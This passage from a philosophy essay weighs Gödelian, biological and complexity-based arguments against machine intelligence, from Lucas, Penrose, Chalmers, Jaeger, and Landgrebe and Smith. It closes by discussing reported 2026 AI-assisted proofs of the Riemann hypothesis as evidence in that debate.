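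People often see that a system is consistent when the system itself cannot prove it. Most mathematicians, for example, believe that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. But Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of arithmetic using different axioms. A reviewer of *Shadows of the Mind* in the London Review of Books concludes that someone who sees that arithmetic is consistent may be relying on another formal system. If a person can see something that one system cannot prove, the person isn't that system but could still be a different one.

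Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture he said that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or there are mathematical problems that nobody can ever solve. Lucas believes that Gödel privately rejected the second possibility, but the theorem does not rule it out.

### Penrose's new argument

Roger Penrose set out a version of the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and a new one in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He considers what mathematicians could establish in principle, setting aside slips that they would correct on reflection. A system is sound if everything it proves is true. In Chalmers's simplified version, the new argument runs:

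1. Suppose that some formal system F captures all my powers of mathematical reasoning. For short, "I am F".
2. I know that my reasoning is sound. So if I am F, then F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with "I am F" as an extra axiom.
3. It follows that the Gödel statement of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove this statement.
5. But I have just worked out that it is true, using only my own reasoning and the assumption that I am F. Those are exactly the resources of F′.
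6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same argument applies to any other formal system.

The argument avoids Benacerraf's objection because nobody has to examine F and decide whether it is sound. F's soundness follows from the assumption that I am F and my knowledge that I am sound. Chalmers thought this version was much better than earlier ones and could not find an obvious mistake in it.

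Chalmers eventually located the problem in step 2. A thinker who is certain of being sound can run into a contradiction whether or not it is a computer. Consider the statement "I do not believe this statement". If the thinker believes it, it is false, and the thinker is unsound. A thinker certain of its own soundness can therefore infer that it does not believe the statement. But that makes the statement true, so the thinker now believes it. Since nothing in this reasoning assumes that the thinker follows an algorithm, Chalmers concluded that Penrose had blamed the wrong assumption, and that people may be sound but can't be certain of it.

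Penrose (1996) replied that the contradiction disappears if the thinker makes only claims of the form "this computation never stops". He imagined a being that always judges such claims correctly and trusts its own judgement. No computer could be such a being, but the idea is not contradictory, because "I do not believe this statement" is not a claim about a computation if the believer is not a computer.

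This reply shows that being certain of one's own soundness is not always absurd. It also shows that a computer could not consistently have this certainty, so a person who claims to have it is already claiming not to be a computer. Penrose's argument then needs independent evidence that mathematicians have such certainty and are right to have it. In support, he argues that science would collapse if mathematics were fundamentally unsound. But science needs only that mathematics be reliable, and people can have good evidence of that without being certain.

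Mathematicians' mistakes raise a further difficulty. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found the error for 11 years. Penrose regards such errors as correctable departures from an ideal. He admits it may seem reasonable to think that actual mathematicians are computers striving for an ideal that no computer can fully reach, but he asks how they could then come so close to it. However, a computer can come close to an uncomputable standard. No algorithm can tell for every program whether it will stop, but an ordinary one can give the right answer for a great many programs.

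A computer can also reach beliefs without proving them. *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument*, on the website Reducing Suffering, points out that a computation could produce the intuition that a Gödel statement is true by steps that look nothing like a proof of it. Such a computer would sometimes be wrong, as people are.

### Quantum events in the brain

If the mind is physical but not computable, physics must contain something that is not computable. Penrose looks for it in a gap in quantum theory. In that theory, a particle can be in a combination of several states at once, called a superposition. A measurement finds the particle in only one of these states, and physicists disagree about how this happens. Penrose proposes that gravity is responsible. A superposition of two arrangements of matter is also a superposition of two shapes of space and time. He believes this superposition is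 unstable and soon settles into one shape or the other.

Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that brains use this process. Cells contain thin protein tubes called microtubules. They proposed that large numbers of the protein molecules in these tubes enter a superposition together. In their account, when enough mass is involved, the superposition collapses into one arrangement, and this changes the strength of connections among perhaps thousands of neurons. Penrose thinks that the collapse could follow a law that no algorithm can simulate.

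The proposal claims that gravity ends superpositions, that brains use this, and that the outcome is not computable. Only the last claim would stop a computer from imitating a brain, and it has the least support. Penrose described his physical reasons for expecting it as "admittedly far from conclusive", and said that the theory he needed had yet to be discovered. Other physicists had developed very similar accounts of how superpositions end, but in these the outcome is random, which a computer with a source of random numbers could imitate.

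The biology is doubtful too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stanley Klein objected that quantum effects would be hard to find in the brain because it is so warm and its proteins are so floppy. Penrose accepted that it was a fundamental problem to explain how a superposition could survive in microtubules and spread from one neuron to the next.

An experiment could not detect uncomputability directly, because any finite set of results matches the output of some program. Penrose compares this to determinism. Nobody can observe that planets move deterministically, but astronomers can test Newton's theory in other ways, and mathematicians can show that the theory is deterministic. Evidence for his view would likewise have to come from a successful theory that turned out to be uncomputable.

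The Gödel argument also creates a problem for Penrose's physics. Turing imagined a computer with an "oracle", a component that determines whether any ordinary program will stop. No algorithm can do everything this device does, but it still has Gödel statements of its own. So does a device with a more powerful oracle that answers questions about the first device, and so on. Penrose accepts that his argument therefore rules out all these devices as models of the mind, and infers that understanding is "something very mysterious". A simpler explanation is that the argument depends on people's supposed certainty about themselves, as Chalmers said, and has little to do with computers.

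### Organisms and the uses of a screwdriver

The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, reaches a similar conclusion from the study of living things. He starts with the fact that organisms make themselves. A cell's metabolism produces proteins and fats. The proteins fold into working shapes only if the fluid inside the cell is closely regulated, and the cell regulates it with a membrane and transport proteins that its metabolism made. Each process depends on the others, and all of them stop if the cell dies.

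Jaeger draws three conclusions:

- An organism has a goal of its own, which is to stay alive, while people give an algorithm its goals.
- A computer keeps its software separate from its hardware so that it can run any program, whereas a cell's genes help to build the very molecules that read them.
- Organisms live in a "large world", where most problems are badly defined and information is scarce or misleading. An algorithm lives in a "small world" of data and rules that somebody has already defined.

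The last difference matters most for intelligence. Before an organism can solve a problem, it must work out which features of its surroundings are relevant. An algorithm can search for the relevant features only after somebody has specified what it should search through, and that choice already requires a judgement about relevance.

Jaeger developed this point with Andrea Roli and Stuart Kauffman in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022). A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint or wedge a door. The uses have no natural order, and nobody can deduce the next one from those already known, because each depends on what someone is trying to do and what else is at hand. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman conclude that no list made in advance could contain every use. They argue that evolution and human inventors keep finding new ones, but that an algorithm is confined to the possibilities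 its programmers defined.

They are probably right about the list, but an algorithm doesn't need one. A short program can generate endlessly many sentences from a fixed vocabulary, including descriptions of uses that its programmer never considered. The hard part is picking out the uses that would work, but a machine can do this as people do, by trying things and observing the results. Brains also receive information about the world through a fixed set of nerves. If that doesn't confine a person to a small world, it is unclear why a camera and a robot arm must confine a computer to one.

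Natural selection gave organisms the drive to stay alive, so they did not choose that goal. A machine that pursued only the goals people gave it could still design a better machine, which is all Good's argument requires.

Jaeger's view of emergence is less clear. He says that computer programs show only weak emergence, in which behaviour is surprising because it is computationally irreducible, while in organisms new rules emerge that govern the whole. He believes that organisms break no laws of physics but behave in ways that nobody could foresee even in principle. Yet he grants that computers can simulate self-producing systems, and that the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to do so with patterns of cells like those in the Game of Life. If the molecules in a living cell obey ordinary physics, a detailed enough simulation should develop the new rules too, unless those rules are strongly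 emergent.

Jaeger answers that any simulation of an organism must be incomplete, citing mathematical arguments by the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. Jaeger also thinks that even a complete simulation would not be alive, because it would not have to work to keep existing. Both claims may be true, but an incomplete, lifeless simulation could still solve problems.

### Systems too complex to model

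In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that a computer can run only mathematical models, and that to match human intelligence it would need an adequate model of the human nervous system. They think no such mathematical model is possible because the nervous system is a complex system in a strict sense. Its parts and the ways they interact change, energy constantly flows through it, its behaviour depends on its surroundings, and tiny differences can have large effects. They argue that machine learning does not solve this problem because past data from such a system are not representative of its future behaviour.

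This is a good argument against predicting exactly what a particular person will say next year, but an intelligent machine does not have to do that. Meteorologists cannot forecast the storms of a given day next summer, but their models still produce realistic storms. Similarly, a simulated brain might soon have different thoughts from the original and be no less intelligent. The emulation argument requires only roughly the same patterns of behaviour.

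Engineers also do not have to model a nervous system. Developers trained language models on text, with little regard for how neurons work. Landgrebe and Smith expected machines to remain unable to converse, because what people say depends on an endless variety of contexts. Language models now converse on almost any subject. They make mistakes, especially in unfamiliar situations, which lends some support to the point about unrepresentative data. But people also do badly in situations unlike any they have met before.

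### A machine that is not a computer

Chalmers replies to Lucas and Penrose that the machines in a singularity need not be computers. Engineers could try to build devices that use whatever physical process brains use.

The reply works against most of these critics even if their own premises are granted. Penrose believes the relevant process is physical. Jaeger predicts that if anyone creates artificial general intelligence, it will come from a biology laboratory. Lucas says people might one day create minds by building very complicated systems, although he would not call these machines. Landgrebe and Smith's argument concerns models, and someone who grew an artificial brain would not need a model of everything it did.

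But the reply shows only that an intelligence explosion is possible, not that it is likely. The feedback loop described earlier relies on software that anyone can copy in moments, and a living brain or a delicate quantum device would be harder to copy. If each new researcher had to be grown or assembled, research effort would rise much more slowly, and the minimum time between generations might be years.

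### What the arguments predict

These positions differ in what they expect computers to be unable to do:

| Position | What a computer could do | Where it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas | Outperform people in nearly every respect | Producing its own Gödel statement as true |
| Penrose | Calculate and repeat stored answers | Sustained questioning that requires understanding |
| Jaeger | Outperform people on well-defined problems, including long proofs | Setting its own goals, common sense, badly defined problems |
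| Landgrebe and Smith | Well-defined tasks with representative data | Open-ended conversation and social life |

Penrose takes mathematical understanding as his main example of something beyond computation, so mathematics is the best test of his prediction, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is important evidence. Levent Alpöge worked on the proof with Claude for about six weeks and announced it on 20 November 2026. *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (Techno-Science, 2026) reports that Alpöge chose which approaches to explore while Claude proposed and developed arguments, and that he says Claude far surpassed him in the final stages. He also credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026).

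The proof is about 17 million lines in the language Lean. A small program called the kernel checks every step against basic logical axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. The day after the announcement, two organisations that work on Lean and its mathematical library confirmed that the proof was correct.

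Techno-Science reports that Alpöge does not yet understand all the arguments. A defender of Penrose could say that Alpöge supplied the understanding and Claude did the calculation, but Alpöge could not have supplied understanding that he did not have. Claude also could not have retrieved a stored answer, which is how Penrose thought a computer might appear to understand, because nobody had an answer yet.

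Another defence is that Claude merely recombined human ideas. An earlier result gives this some support. On 6 October OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating found that this proof used many ideas that people had already toyed with but had not managed to put together. But at first glance, the proof of the full hypothesis looked completely different to him. In any case, mathematicians also build on other people's ideas, and combining familiar ones in a way nobody else had managed is usually a sign of understanding.

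The proofs are therefore strong evidence against the view that a computer must lack whatever people use to do original mathematics. They bear much less on Jaeger's position, because he expected algorithms to do well at long proofs, and a famous conjecture is an unusually well-defined problem. An earlier episode is slightly more relevant to his position. In August, a member of Anthropic's staff asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it improved a longstanding result about how many of the relevant zeros must lie where Riemann conjectured. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes this as an unintended by-product of the request. Claude had found something worth proving that nobody had asked for, although it stayed close to the original problem.

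None of this affects the Gödel argument itself. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a certain program, which searches for a counterexample, will never stop. Penrose's argument relies on statements of this kind. But Claude and Alpöge proved the hypothesis from Lean's fixed axioms, so a formal system can prove it. Those axioms have their own Gödel statement, which cannot be proved in Lean if the axioms are consistent, so Lucas can accept every AI proof of 2026 and still make the same argument.

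The Gödelian argument has survived because it predicts so little. In the test that is supposed to separate minds from machines, the subject is shown a formal system that captures its own reasoning and must correctly see that the system's Gödel statement is true. No person has passed this test, because nobody has such a system to show them. A machine with this one limitation could still design its successor. Lucas himself called the question on which machines fail "niggling, even trivial".
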